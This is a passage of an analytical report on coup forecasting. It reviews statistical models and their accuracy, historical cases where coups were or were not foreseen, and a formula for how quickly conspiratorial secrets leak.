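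Coup models lack some of the data a forecaster would most like to have. Beger and Ward left out data on the military because the records have too many gaps, and they note that rivalry inside an army is hard to measure. They left out the timing of elections partly because it can give a model information from the future, which would improve its test results misleadingly. For example, Ghana's 1966 coup led to an election in 1969. A column counting the years to the next election would show, in early 1966, an election three years away that nobody could yet have known about.

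The simplest common method for turning such a table into forecasts is *logistic regression*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability of an attempt, each *x* is a predictor, and the computer chooses the *b* values that best fit the past data. Raising a predictor by one unit multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *b*, so each predictor works much like a clue with its own likelihood ratio. For example, if the predictor were a recent coup and its *b* were 1.1, a recent coup would triple the odds of an attempt.

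Beger and Ward used two methods that can start from a long list of predictors. *Lasso regression* is a version of logistic regression that penalizes large *b* values, which pushes the least useful ones to zero. A *random forest* builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data, and averages their answers. It can pick up combinations, such as a long-serving leader being in danger only if the country is also poor. They averaged the two methods to get an *ensemble*, a forecast that combines several models, and they did this separately for successful and failed coups. The chance of any attempt then follows from

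P(attempt) = 1 − (1 − P(success)) × (1 − P(failure))

For Turkey in 2017 they put the two risks at 4% and 6%, which gives about 10%.

The *split-population model* that Beger and colleagues used in 2014 handles countries like Sweden better. It multiplies the hazard, which is the chance of an irregular change of leader this month given how long the country has gone without one, by the chance that the country is at risk at all. A country with a 2% hazard and a 50% chance of being at risk gets a forecast of 1%. Sweden's forecast stays near zero whatever its hazard, because it is very unlikely to be at risk. To fit the model, the researchers had to treat every spell as immune if it had not ended in an irregular change by the close of the data. They acknowledge that some of those countries may just not have had their coup yet.

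A model with enough predictors can fit past coups almost perfectly and still be useless for predicting next year's. Modelers therefore test their models on years they didn't use to fit them. Beger and Ward fitted their 2017 models to coups up to 2006 and forecast coups from 2007 to 2016.

### What the test scores mean

Besides the AUC-ROC, Beger and Ward report the *AUC-PR*, the area under the precision-recall curve. It is roughly the average precision as the forecaster lowers the alarm threshold to catch more events. Guessing scores only the base rate on this measure, compared with 0.5 on the AUC-ROC. Predictive Heuristics later published forecasts for 2020 using only random forests, which it tested on the years 2010 to 2019.

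| Model and event | Test years | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 model, any attempt | 2007–2016 | 0.806 | 0.052 |
| 2017 model, successful coup | 2007–2016 | 0.732 | 0.038 |
| 2017 model, failed attempt | 2007–2016 | 0.836 | 0.030 |
| 2020 model, any attempt | 2010–2019 | 0.810 | 0.047 |
| 2020 model, successful coup | 2010–2019 | 0.781 | 0.043 |
| 2020 model, failed attempt | 2010–2019 | 0.800 | 0.021 |

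For coup attempts of any kind, the 2020 model has a respectable AUC-ROC of 0.81 but an AUC-PR of only 0.047. Attempts occurred in 1.2% of the country-years tested, so the model's AUC-PR was about four times what guessing would achieve, but about 19 in 20 of its alarms were false.

The test covered about 1,500 country-years, 18 of them with a coup attempt. If precision stayed near 5% at the point where the model had caught half of these attempts, it would have flagged 180 country-years to catch nine. A foreign ministry would have had to watch an average of 18 countries a year for a decade, and it would still have missed the other nine attempts. Watching 18 countries is much easier than watching 150, and the list might be enough to decide where to post an extra diplomat, but it isn't enough to justify evacuating an embassy.

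The scores are also uncertain because there are so few events. The test included only ten successful coups, so the AUC-ROC of 0.781 has a margin of error of about 0.17 either way, by a standard approximation. The table therefore can't show whether successful coups are harder to predict than failed ones.

Scores from other projects often can't be compared with these. The 2026 preprint *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* tests five models on many kinds of instability events, which occur in 11.4% of its country-years. That is more than nine times the rate of coup attempts in the 2020 test, so a model could reach much higher precision there without being better at separating dangerous countries from safe ones.

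### Why accuracy does not last

The best-known early model came from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues reported that it could distinguish countries headed for instability from stable ones two years ahead, with over 80% accuracy. It used only regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighboring countries and state discrimination against minorities. The model predicted political instability in general, including civil wars as well as coups.

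The model was also tested on a sample that matched each onset of instability with a few stable cases. Stable cases are far more common in the real world, so if instability began in 2% of country-years, the same 80% accuracy would mean that fewer than 8% of the model's warnings were correct.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues re-examined that model in *The Future Is a Moving Target* (2020). They found that it predicted best between 1995 and 2004, the years Goldstone's team had used to test it, and relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings alone did not explain the decline. A model that predicts well in years it was not built on may still do worse in the next decade, because conditions can change.

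The 2017 coup models also scored lower on later data, although the model itself may not be the cause. Beger and Ward's lasso model for successful coups had an AUC-PR of 0.088 on held-back cases from before 2007, but only 0.020 on the years from 2007 to 2016. Its AUC-ROC fell only slightly, from 0.801 to 0.766. Beger and Ward point out that coups had become rarer, and the AUC-PR falls with the base rate even if the model ranks cases equally well. The earlier test was also easier because its cases were drawn at random, so a model could be trained on Bolivia in 1979 and 1981 and then tested on Bolivia in 1980.

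The changing base rate distorts the models' probabilities as well as their scores. Ward and Beger (2017), in *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, forecast about five coup attempts for the year. They warned that this was probably too high, because the models were trained on data from decades with five to ten attempts a year, and there had been only two to four a year since 2001. The United States ranked 103rd out of 161 countries for risk, partly because its infant mortality is high for a rich democracy. That ranking may have been reasonable, but the estimated risk of 2% was hard to believe, since it exceeded the average country's actual rate in the 2010s.

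Then coups became more common again. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2023) counted 13 attempts in Africa alone over about three years from 2020, eight of them successful. EIFO, Denmark's export credit agency, also noted the rise when it built a model of political risk for 2025. Anyone who had lowered the forecasts to match the quiet 2010s would have predicted too few coups.

One remedy is to fit separate models to separate eras. *Population Age Structure and the Vulnerability of States to Coups d'État* (Cincotta, 2023) predicts successful coups mainly from the median age of a country's population. Cincotta found that the risk fell sharply at every age level after the Cold War, so he fitted one model to 1970–1989 and another to 1995–2019, leaving out the years between. This works in hindsight, but a forecaster in 1992 could not have known that the old model no longer applied. Forecasters today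 have the same problem, because they don't know whether the rise in coups since 2020 is temporary or the start of a new era.

In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) observe that coup attempts have declined over time while the share that succeed has stayed fairly stable. Governments may have become harder to overthrow, officers may have had less to gain, or information may have spread differently. An ordinary regression cannot distinguish between these explanations, so Baker and colleagues build a model in which an attempt begins only if overthrowing the regime would benefit those who join, and succeeds only if enough of them join to outweigh the regime's strength. They aim more to explain coups than to forecast them, but the reason for the decline matters to forecasters too. If coups declined because there was less to gain, they could return as soon as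 power became worth seizing again.

### Do monthly forecasts or news reports narrow the window?

A country-year forecast covers twelve months, so by December its newest data are almost a year old. Some forecasters have tried to improve on this by making monthly forecasts. CoupCast, which Curtis Bell created at the nonprofit One Earth Future, estimated each national leader's risk of a coup month by month. In 2019 The Economist's *How to predict a coup* called it perhaps the most rigorous forecast of its kind, but noted that any such model is hard to build because coups are rare.

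A monthly model needs predictors that change from month to month, and income and infant mortality hardly change that fast. Beger and colleagues added counts of protests, threats and clashes that software extracted from news reports. In Thailand, the estimated chance of belonging to the group at risk stayed at its maximum, so all the changes in the forecast came from the faster-changing signals. In Ukraine, the estimate rose tenfold between November 2013 and February 2014, when President Yanukovych fled.

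That is real information about timing, but the starting risk was very low. Beger and colleagues then issued forecasts for April to September 2014. Ukraine, whose president had just fled and which had just lost Crimea, had the highest forecast in the world. They gave it a 28% chance of another irregular change of leader, or about 5% a month if spread evenly. The average country-month in their data has a risk of 0.17%, so the model's information about Ukraine had a likelihood ratio of about 33. Reaching even odds for a single month would have taken a ratio of almost 600.

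The test scores suggest that the model was better at identifying the country than the month. Its AUC-ROC was 0.839 for country-months and 0.959 when the researchers combined the same forecasts into country-years. They estimated that, at their chosen alarm threshold, the model caught about 25% of irregular changes and that about half of its alarms fell within six months of one. The test period contained only eight months with an irregular change, so the 25% amounts to about two events. Several correct alarms may also have come from a single crisis, so the 50% precision, which would be remarkable for a coup model, is uncertain.

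News reports capture open conflict best, which plotters try to avoid until they are ready. Of the irregular exits that Beger and colleagues studied, 38% followed mass protests and 35% were classic military coups, so a model based on news reports could score well by predicting the protests. Madagascar's coup in October 2025 followed weeks of demonstrations that any count of protests would have registered. By contrast, ISS Africa's *Is the AU failing coup countries?* describes Niger before its July 2023 coup as relatively stable politically and making economic progress, though insiders knew of the danger.

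Adding news reports doesn't necessarily shorten the forecast window either. *A Global Early-Warning System* uses two large databases of news events but still makes its predictions for whole country-years. Even with daily news data, a forecast for a whole year doesn't show when in that year the risk is highest.

### Forecasts that came before the coup

The fairest test is a forecast published before the event. Beger and colleagues delivered one on 8 May 2014. It ranked Thailand fifth, with a 6% chance of an irregular change of leadership between April and September. A court had removed Thailand's prime minister on 7 May, and the army took power two weeks after the forecast. The model used data only up to March, so this counts as a success in naming a likely country, although anyone following the news from Bangkok in May would probably have put the risk well above 6%.

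For the rest of the top twenty, a high rank gave little indication of when a coup would happen. Guinea ranked sixth and had its coup in 2021. Turkey ranked eighth, two years before its failed coup. Mali, where soldiers seized power in 2020 and again in 2021, ranked nineteenth. Greece, Romania and Israel also made the list, partly because the researchers count any case in which protests drive a leader from office.

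Ward and Beger's 2017 list ranked Thailand, Burundi, Turkey, the Central African Republic and Chad among the countries most likely to have a coup attempt. None of the five is known to have had one that year, while the army forced out Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe. This doesn't show that the forecast was bad, because if five countries each have a risk of about 10%, there is a 59% chance that none will have an attempt. It takes many years of forecasts to tell a good list from a poor one, and few projects last that long.

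*Predicting Regime Change*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits the forecasting project CoupCast with predicting the 2021 upheavals in Chad and Mali. Mali's was easy to predict because the country had had a coup in August 2020. CoupCast's public estimates end in August 2021, a few days before the coup in Guinea. The project moved to the University of Central Florida that December and later came under Powell's direction at the University of Kentucky. In January 2026 its page still listed a relaunch for spring 2025, which does not appear to have happened.

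Old estimates from CoupCast, the best-known monthly forecast, are still available in the files of REIGN, its companion dataset on leaders and elections. They cover the months before Myanmar's coup of February 2021, so researchers can check where CoupCast ranked the country. Researchers can't do the same for Niger and Gabon in 2023 or for Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin in 2025, because CoupCast had stopped by then.

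Past coups are such a strong predictor that a country's history gives some idea of which of these cases would have been easy to predict. The list of 45 irregular changes between 2001 and early 2014 that Beger and colleagues used includes Guinea-Bissau four times, Madagascar twice and Niger once, but not Gabon, Benin or Myanmar. Special forces tried to overthrow Benin's elected government in December 2025, according to Journal of Democracy's *How the United States Is Raising the Risk of African Coups*. A model that relied on recent coups would have had little basis for predicting that attempt.

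Cincotta's model does better on some of these countries. His highest-risk group is countries with a median age of 20.5 years or less, and fewer than a quarter of the world's states were still in it by 2020. Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, where the median age is about 19, both had successful coups after he published. Myanmar's median age is close to 30, so his model would have put its risk fairly low. Cincotta considers the probabilities too uncertain to forecast individual countries and uses them for groups.

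Analysts without a formal model have a mixed record too. On the day of Niger's coup, GZERO Media (2023) recalled that in early 2022 it had judged Niger the West African country most at risk of the next coup. It named the right country, but the coup came about a year and a half later. In September 2023, two weeks after Gabon's coup, Adegoke (2023, *Congo Basin poses the highest risk for Africa's next coup*) reported that analysts were watching Cameroon, Congo-Brazzaville and Equatorial Guinea. The next successful coups in Africa were in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. Before Madagascar's, a forecasting crowd put the chance of a successful coup somewhere in Africa at 28%, but it was not asked which country (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa*).

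In the most recent case, on 29 August 2026, mutinous soldiers in Niger attacked the presidential palace and the state broadcaster before loyal troops defeated them, according to *Niger Coup Attempt & ICRG Risk Metrics*, a commentary from PRS Group, a company that sells risk ratings. A model based on past coups would have shown an elevated risk in Niger, because the ruling junta had itself taken power only three years earlier.

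### Forecasts that came afterwards

Ward and Beger's model ranked Turkey 11th for risk of a failed coup in 2016, but they ran this test after the event. They gave the model only data from before 2016, which is a legitimate way to test it. The same test ranked Turkey only 26th for risk of any coup attempt, and their forecast for 2015 had not rated it a high risk.

Even a careful test of this kind is easier than real forecasting. The modelers know which coups happened while they choose the predictors and the method, and they can keep adjusting until the famous cases come out well. Predictive Heuristics lists this among the reasons its own forecasts might do worse than its tests. The same caution applies to an International Monetary Fund model. In *Political Fragility*, Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024) report that it gave a high probability to most of the coups of 2020 to 2023,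 although it was not trained on those years. That is evidence of good recall, but judging precision would also require knowing how many countries with a high probability had no coup.

The LSE students' account is harder to assess because it gives examples instead of accuracy scores. Of the ten past cases most similar to Burkina Faso's, nine later had coups. Haiti's predicted probability in 2024 was about 0.3, which the students call relatively low, but it was 1.57 standard deviations above the country's average. They count this as a success for the second measure because an event they classify as a coup followed within weeks.

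A 0.3 probability of a coup would be extraordinarily high, since 150 countries at that level would have 45 coups a year. The model's output must therefore be a score for ranking countries and not a calibrated probability. If each country's risk score is normally distributed around its own average, about 6% of countries, or nine out of 150, will be at least 1.57 standard deviations above their averages at any time. To judge the prediction, a reader would need to know what happened in the other eight.

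The weakest claims of this sort involve no forecast. Masunda (2025), in *Predicting coups in real time*, argues that a random forest would have given three to six months' early warning of the 2021 coup in Guinea, followed by a critical alert as conditions worsened. He notes that President Alpha Condé had changed the constitution to win a third term, bread and fuel prices had risen, and the government had cut the army's budget. He also notes that Mamady Doumbouya, who led the coup, had complained that his special forces lacked resources, and that the defense minister had moved them from the capital to a base in Forecariah.

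All of this may have contributed to the coup, but Masunda doesn't report any model's estimate of the probability of a coup in Guinea. The accuracy figures he quotes, such as an AUC of 0.942, come from other researchers' work on other prediction tasks. He also chose the signs already knowing that the coup had happened. In neighboring Côte d'Ivoire, President Alassane Ouattara won a disputed third term in October 2020, the same month as Condé, and no coup followed.

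## Has anyone warned of a particular coup before it happened?

People have warned of particular coups before they happened, sometimes months ahead and sometimes only hours. None of the warnings below came from a statistical model. They came from spies, a mayor, an officer recruited into a plot, and politicians who drew conclusions from a president's appointments. These cases have unusually good records, which is why they are here, so they can't show how often anyone detects a coup plot. (They also suffer from the selection effect.)

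### Moscow, 1991

Hard-line Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev on 18 August 1991 and announced the next morning that he was too ill to govern. Their coup collapsed within three days.

US analysts had described something very similar in "The Soviet Cauldron", a memo of 25 April written for the National Security Council and included in CIA's *At Cold War's End*, a collection of declassified assessments. They warned that leaders of the army, the interior ministry and the KGB, the Soviet security service, were preparing to use force in politics. Some had called publicly for tougher measures, and the armed forces were retiring or sidelining officers who leaned towards democracy. On 28 March about 50,000 troops had deployed into Moscow so smoothly that the analysts thought a command structure for such an operation must already exist. They expected any takeover to start in Moscow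 and to put a "committee of national salvation" in charge, probably under a less tarnished name. They thought a takeover's long-term prospects were poor.

The plotters called themselves the State Committee for the State of Emergency, and they failed. But the memo wrongly predicted that they would begin by arresting or killing Boris Yeltsin, the leader of the Russian republic, whom they left free to organize the resistance. It gave no date, and said reformers would be at risk of a putsch for several years. This was good strategic warning in Davis's sense, but no one could have used it to decide when to strengthen Gorbachev's guard.

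In June 1991, Gavriil Popov, the mayor of Moscow, warned Jack Matlock, then the US ambassador, of a coup. Matlock tells the story in Carnegie Council's *Ambassador Jack Matlock on the 1991 Soviet Coup Attempt* (2011). Popov was visiting to say goodbye before Matlock left his post, and Matlock assumed that the KGB had bugged the room. While they chatted about city politics, Popov wrote on a slip of paper that a coup against Gorbachev was being organized and could come at any time, even the next day. He wanted the Americans to tell Yeltsin, who was in Washington. Matlock wrote back to ask who was behind it. Popov wrote down four surnames, then tore up the paper and put the pieces in his pocket.

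Popov's list named KGB head Vladimir Kryuchkov, Defense Minister Dmitry Yazov, Prime Minister Valentin Pavlov and parliament chairman Anatoly Lukyanov. The first three were among the leaders of the August coup. The list left out several others, whom the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Warned Him About Coup Plot, Gorbachev Says* (1991) identifies as the vice president, the interior minister and Gorbachev's chief of staff.

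Yeltsin asked the Americans to warn Gorbachev, and Washington sent Matlock. Matlock left out the names of the alleged plotters because he couldn't confirm them, and because an American ambassador who accused the heads of the army, the KGB, the government and parliament of treason might seem to be deliberately making trouble. He told Gorbachev only that the United States had information that was more than a rumor. Gorbachev laughed at first, then thanked him and said he had everything under control.

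Matlock suspected that Gorbachev had a different threat in mind. Pavlov had asked parliament that week for some of the president's powers, and Gorbachev had the request voted down the day after the warning. Without names, he could have taken the warning to be about Pavlov's request, which he already knew about. If he had been given the names, he would have heard that the defense minister and the head of the KGB were involved too, although he might not have believed it.

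*Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Telephone Conversation* (Fitzwater, 1991) puts President George H. W. Bush's call to Gorbachev on 21 June. Matlock places his own visit on the day before, which makes the lead time 59 days, plenty of time to replace a minister. But Popov had said the coup might come the next day, so a government that went on alert for two weeks would have seen nothing happen and probably concluded that he was wrong.

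According to Matlock, Bush accidentally named Popov as the source during that call, which was on a line the KGB maintained. Gorbachev also said in 2011 that Bush had cited information from Popov, according to AFP. Popov later told Matlock that the slip may have helped, because Kryuchkov would have realized there was a leak and stopped preparing. The plotters were badly prepared in August, but Popov was only guessing at the reason.

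The surviving accounts rely on memory and don't fully agree. Gorbachev's aides told the Los Angeles Times that Bush had given some names. He may have done so by telephone, although Matlock had given none in person. Gorbachev's assistant Anatoly Chernyaev later wrote that Matlock had brought an intelligence report, but Matlock says he had carefully avoided calling it that. After the coup, the White House said it wasn't sure that the June warning concerned the same plot. But Matlock argues in The Foreign Service Journal (2011) that the conspirators' identity should not have surprised Bush, since the embassy had sent Washington the four names.

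### A deadline on the calendar

The best clue to the date of the coup was public. Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty on 20 August that would give much of Moscow's power to the Soviet republics. Hard-liners who wanted to stop it had to act before then.

About a week before the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev, US intelligence officials told the White House there was "a real possibility" that hard-liners would act to block the new union treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Experts Saw Coup--and Its Failure--Coming* (1991). The officials admitted that they knew too little about any coup plans for President Bush to act on the warning. On 16 August, Alexander Yakovlev, once one of Gorbachev's closest aides, left the Communist Party and warned publicly that a coup was in the works, according to another Los Angeles Times article, *U.S. Sovietologists’ Record Mixed but CIA Nominee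 Is on the Money* (1991).

The next day Bush's daily intelligence briefing led with opposition to the treaty, according to an account cited in Berkowitz and Richelson's *The CIA Vindicated*. Bush asked Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, whether to take it seriously. Gates recalls saying yes, because the treaty left the conservatives with one last chance. But Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, told Berkowitz and Richelson that he never received a warning that a coup was about to occur. Both men may be right, because a report that hard-liners have a strong reason to act this week is a much weaker warning than a report that they have decided to act.

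A deadline can still help a forecaster a great deal. Suppose the risk of a coup this year is 20%, or about 0.4% a week if spread evenly. If half of that risk falls in the week before the treaty, that week's risk is 10%, even though the forecaster knows nothing more about the plotters. Rumors help much less. According to *Night of the Living Coup*, an internal history by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, unverified stories of paratroopers hiding in the woods around Moscow and of secret military alerts had circulated since the previous November. No coup came for nine months, so by August another such story was weak evidence of one.

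Berkowitz and Richelson suggest that the plotters' incompetence made the August 1991 Soviet coup attempt harder to detect in advance. In January, US intelligence had given good warning of the Soviet crackdown in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, because it saw troops moving and communications links being set up. The August plotters made so few preparations that there was little to detect beforehand. Many army and KGB units didn't know their role, and much of the military leadership learned of the coup only after it started. Once the coup began, the lack of preparation helped US analysts judge quickly that it would fail.

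### Ankara, 2016

The Turkish government had only a few hours' warning of the coup attempt of 15 July 2016. That afternoon an army major walked into the headquarters of MİT, the national intelligence agency, and said that fellow officers had assigned him to help abduct its director, Hakan Fidan. Published accounts differ on the major's initials and on what he said.

Hürriyet Daily News' *New details on tipoff to MİT on July 15* summarizes the major's statement to prosecutors, in which he said he arrived at 2:20 p.m. He said another officer had told him that they would fetch Fidan by helicopter and that there would be bloodshed. He also said he had warned MİT that it might be a coup. In earlier news stories, he had reported only the kidnapping plot. An agency warned only of a kidnapping might protect one man, when a coup calls for protecting the whole government.

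The major couldn't have given his warning much sooner. The plotters had recalled him from vacation two days before the coup, and according to Cumhuriyet's *The enigma of the coup tip-off officer*, he heard about the unauthorized helicopter flights and the plan to seize Fidan only on the day of the coup. When plotters tell junior recruits nothing until the last day, those recruits can give at most a day's warning.

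MİT passed the tip on fairly quickly. Fidan called the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, at 4 p.m., sent his deputy to see Akar half an hour later and went himself at 6 p.m., according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Major who notified intel agency about coup attempt suspended*. The top commanders then ordered units across the country to stop moving aircraft and armored vehicles, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Intelligence failure in the coup attempt?*.

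MİT also sent the major back to his base as a spy. He found no night flights scheduled and reported that all was quiet. Soon afterwards a plotter called him to fly at once, and he found armed men gathering and helicopters ready to leave. His report was accurate when he made it, but a plot that needs only a few helicopters can go from no visible activity to takeoff within an hour or two.

Daily Sabah (2017), a pro-government newspaper, reports prosecutors' claim that a general in the plot saw Fidan arrive at headquarters and called a fellow plotter to say that arrests were coming. The plotters started the coup about six hours early and had seized Akar by 9 p.m.

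The major's warning came 6 hours and 40 minutes before the plotters seized the chief of staff. It would have come almost 13 hours ahead if the plotters had kept to their timetable, but they moved early because the government acted on the tip.

The change of schedule may still have done the plotters more harm than good. Al-Monitor's *How they blew the coup* (2016), by a journalist who was in Ankara that night, reports that it broke up their command. The commandos sent to seize President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had handed in their phones, so nobody could tell them the new time. They arrived at his hotel around 3 a.m., as originally planned, but he had already left. The article also notes that MİT had received raw reports of coup plans before, which helps explain why officials didn't treat this one as certain.

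### Wagner and Niger, 2023

On 23 June 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Russian mercenary company Wagner, began a mutiny. His fighters occupied the army's headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow before he called them back. He wanted to remove the defense minister and the chief of the general staff but denied trying to overthrow President Vladimir Putin.

US newspapers reported that weekend that American intelligence agencies had picked up signs of Prigozhin's plans in mid-June and briefed senior officials and congressional leaders in the days before the mutiny. The officials quoted said the exact timing was unclear until shortly before it began. Here too there was a deadline, because the defense ministry had ordered irregular fighters to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have deprived Prigozhin of his private army. The US government kept quiet, reportedly because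 Putin might have blamed it for the revolt. Later press reports, citing Western officials, said Prigozhin had planned to capture the two men during their visit to southern Russia but acted early when Russian security services learned of the plan.

These reports rely on unnamed officials who spoke after the mutiny, and the briefings remain secret. The reports are therefore a poor basis for judging how confident the officials were beforehand.

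A month later, on 26 July, the presidential guard in Niger detained President Mohamed Bazoum. France had about 1,500 troops there and the United States about 1,000, yet the coup appears to have surprised both governments. French newspapers reported that President Emmanuel Macron was angry with his foreign intelligence service. GZERO Media had named Niger in its early 2022 warning but had not mentioned the guard.

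Foreign soldiers may have been badly placed to see this coup coming, because they were there to fight jihadist groups, mostly alongside the regular army. The guard's commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, didn't need to move troops across the capital, since his men were already guarding the president. Bazoum had reportedly been about to dismiss him. If that prompted the coup, the plan may have been only days old, and even a well-placed spy would have had nothing to report until shortly before it happened.

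### A plot stopped in Germany

On 7 December 2022, about 3,000 German police and other security personnel raided sites across the country and arrested 25 people. Prosecutors accuse a group around Heinrich XIII Prinz Reuss, a minor aristocrat, of planning to storm parliament with an armed team and install its own government. Many of the group's members belonged to the Reichsbürger movement, which denies that the modern German state is legitimate. The authorities had watched the group for months.

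Nobody can calculate a lead time for this warning, because the attack had no fixed date. Prosecutors say the group was waiting for a signal from a secret international alliance that doesn't exist. It might have attacked without the signal, or argued about it for years. The plan also required recruits with military or police experience, and the police could have heard about it each time the group approached someone. They could act before a date was set because preparing such an attack is a crime. As far as anyone knows, Bazoum had no comparable group to arrest.

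### Do self-coups leave more public traces?

A self-coup, in which the plotter is the sitting leader, might be easier to see coming than a coup by military officers. A president who wants to rule by force needs loyal people in charge of the army and police, and new appointments are usually public. He may also want decrees that make his actions look legal. A colonel plotting a coup can't make such appointments and has no reason to publish anything before he takes power.

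In August 2024, Kim Min-seok, a senior opposition politician in South Korea, said that President Yoon Suk Yeol was preparing for martial law. He pointed to Yoon's choice of a new defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, who had run the presidential security service. Kim Yong-hyun and the commander of military counterintelligence had both gone to the same high school as Yoon. The president's office dismissed the claim, and at his confirmation hearing in September Kim Yong-hyun asked who would accept martial law nowadays. Yoon declared martial law late on 3 December, and troops entered the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside and voted the decree down within about three hours.

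He turned out to be one of its main organizers. The opposition had named the leader and the act more than three months early, apparently by reasoning from public appointments, though it did not know the date. Prosecutors later said that Yoon had been talking about emergency powers since at least March, so the intention already existed in August.

But presidents often give sensitive jobs to people they know, and very few of them declare martial law. The same party had also given a similar warning in November 2016, when its leader, Choo Mi-ae, said there was information that President Park Geun-hye was preparing martial law. Park never declared it, though a document that surfaced in 2018 showed that military officers had drawn up plans for it in early 2017, so the fear wasn't absurd. Someone who remembered the 2016 warning could reasonably have discounted the one in 2024.

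In July 2022 Edson Fachin, the head of Brazil's electoral court, warned that the country could face something worse than the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. President Jair Bolsonaro had spent much of his term attacking the voting system, and he repeated those attacks to foreign ambassadors that same month. He lost the October election but stayed in office until the end of the year. The leader and the motive were therefore public, and so was the window for a coup, since Bolsonaro's successor would take office on 1 January.

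The legal preparation was secret. In January 2023, at the home of Bolsonaro's former justice minister, police found a draft decree that would have let the government intervene in the electoral court. The commanders of the army and air force later testified that Bolsonaro had discussed such measures with them after the election and that they had refused to help. Police also found a plan to kill the president-elect, his running mate and a Supreme Court judge, but disclosed it only in November 2024. The Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of attempting a coup in September 2025 and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison. He denies the charge.

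In both countries, outsiders could see who might act and roughly why, but not the decrees. The useful public traces were appointments in South Korea and speeches in Brazil. The Soviet case suggests that plotters in high office leave such traces even when the leader isn't one of them. The plotters of 1991 already ran the army, the KGB and the government, and the CIA's April memo relied heavily on their speeches and their treatment of reformist officers. Niger's presidential guard, by contrast, left almost no public traces. With so few cases, this pattern is only a reasonable guess. Nobody has yet counted how often similar speeches and appointments are not followed by a coup attempt.

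### Who gave the warning, and how early

The table counts lead time from the first dated warning of each kind to the start of the coup or mutiny.

| Warning | Source | Lead time | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, April 1991 | Analysis of speeches, personnel changes and troop movements | 115 days | The date |
| Soviet Union, June 1991 | A mayor with information about the plotters | 59 days | The date, and the names by the time it reached Gorbachev |
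| Soviet Union, August 1991 | Analysis of a political deadline | About a week | The plan |
| Turkey, 2016 | An officer recruited into the plot | 6 hours 40 minutes | The scale of the plot |
| Wagner, 2023 | US intelligence, by undisclosed means | About a week, according to press reports | The exact timing |
| Niger, 2023 | No specific warning known | None | Everything but the country |
| South Korea, 2024 | Politicians interpreting appointments | More than three months | The date |
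| Brazil, 2022 | Public warnings about a leader who rejected the voting system | Several months | The plan |
| Germany, 2022 | Police and intelligence surveillance | No date to count to | Whether the group would ever act |

Most of the early warnings came from people interpreting public behavior, and none gave a date. Only the Turkish major named the day, and he did so on the afternoon of the coup. A well-placed spy might learn the date earlier, unless the plotters choose it late. The US government did not say how it learned of Prigozhin's plans, so his mutiny doesn't show whether intercepted messages give more warning time than informants do.

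Warning the intended victim did not guarantee safety either. Gorbachev had two months' warning and did little. The Turkish government reacted within hours, but the plotters realized from its reaction that someone had talked, and they started early. Prigozhin seems to have moved early for the same reason. Anyone who acts on a tip should therefore plan for less time than the plotters' timetable allows, unless they first arrest the people who could start the coup early.

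## How fast do secrets leak, and would AI let smaller groups keep them?

The Turkish coup plotters of 2016 had to recruit other officers, and one of those officers went to the intelligence agency's headquarters and informed on them. Anyone who joins a plot can betray it, so large plots should be harder to keep secret than small ones. Some researchers worry that AI systems will take over work that plotters now need people for, which would leave fewer people who could reveal the plot.

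### Grimes's formula

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, made the best-known attempt to calculate how fast secrets leak. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that nobody could have hidden a hoax as large as a faked moon landing. He assumes that everyone in a conspiracy tries to hide it, that each person has the same small chance per year of giving it away, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it. The chance of exposure within *t* years is then

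*L* = 1 − exp(−*t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ])

Here *N* is the number of people, *p* is the yearly chance that any one of them leaks, *t* is the time in years, and exp means *e* to the power of what follows. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person leaks in a given year. For small groups the formula comes to about *N* × *p* × *t*, so doubling either the number of people or the time roughly doubles the risk.

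To estimate *p*, Grimes used three scandals that insiders had made public: PRISM, the NSA internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis; and misleading forensic work at the FBI's laboratory. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each scandal broke, then solved for *p*. PRISM, with 30,000 people over six years, gives about 4 leaks per million people per year. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people over 25 years, gives almost the same rate. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives 245 per million. Grimes used the lowest rate, which favors the conspirators.

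*Illustration 8: five years of secrecy.* The table applies the formula to groups of three sizes, using Grimes's lowest and highest rates.

| People involved | Chance of exposure, lowest rate | Chance of exposure, highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% |

On these figures, the absence of a leak is stronger evidence against a large conspiracy than against a small one. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a conspiracy exists, and five years pass without a leak. At the lowest leak rate, the probability falls to 2% if the conspiracy would need 100,000 people, but stays at almost exactly 10% if it would need only ten, because ten people would probably have kept quiet anyway.

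### Problems with the leak rate

Grimes could only use conspiracies that somebody had exposed. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that nobody knows how many others stayed secret, so the true leak rate could be much lower. Grimes accepts that his choice of cases may have inflated the rate, but points out that he also lowered it by overcounting the conspirators. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's entire staff. If only 1,000 of them knew about the program, the same calculation gives a rate 30 times higher. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

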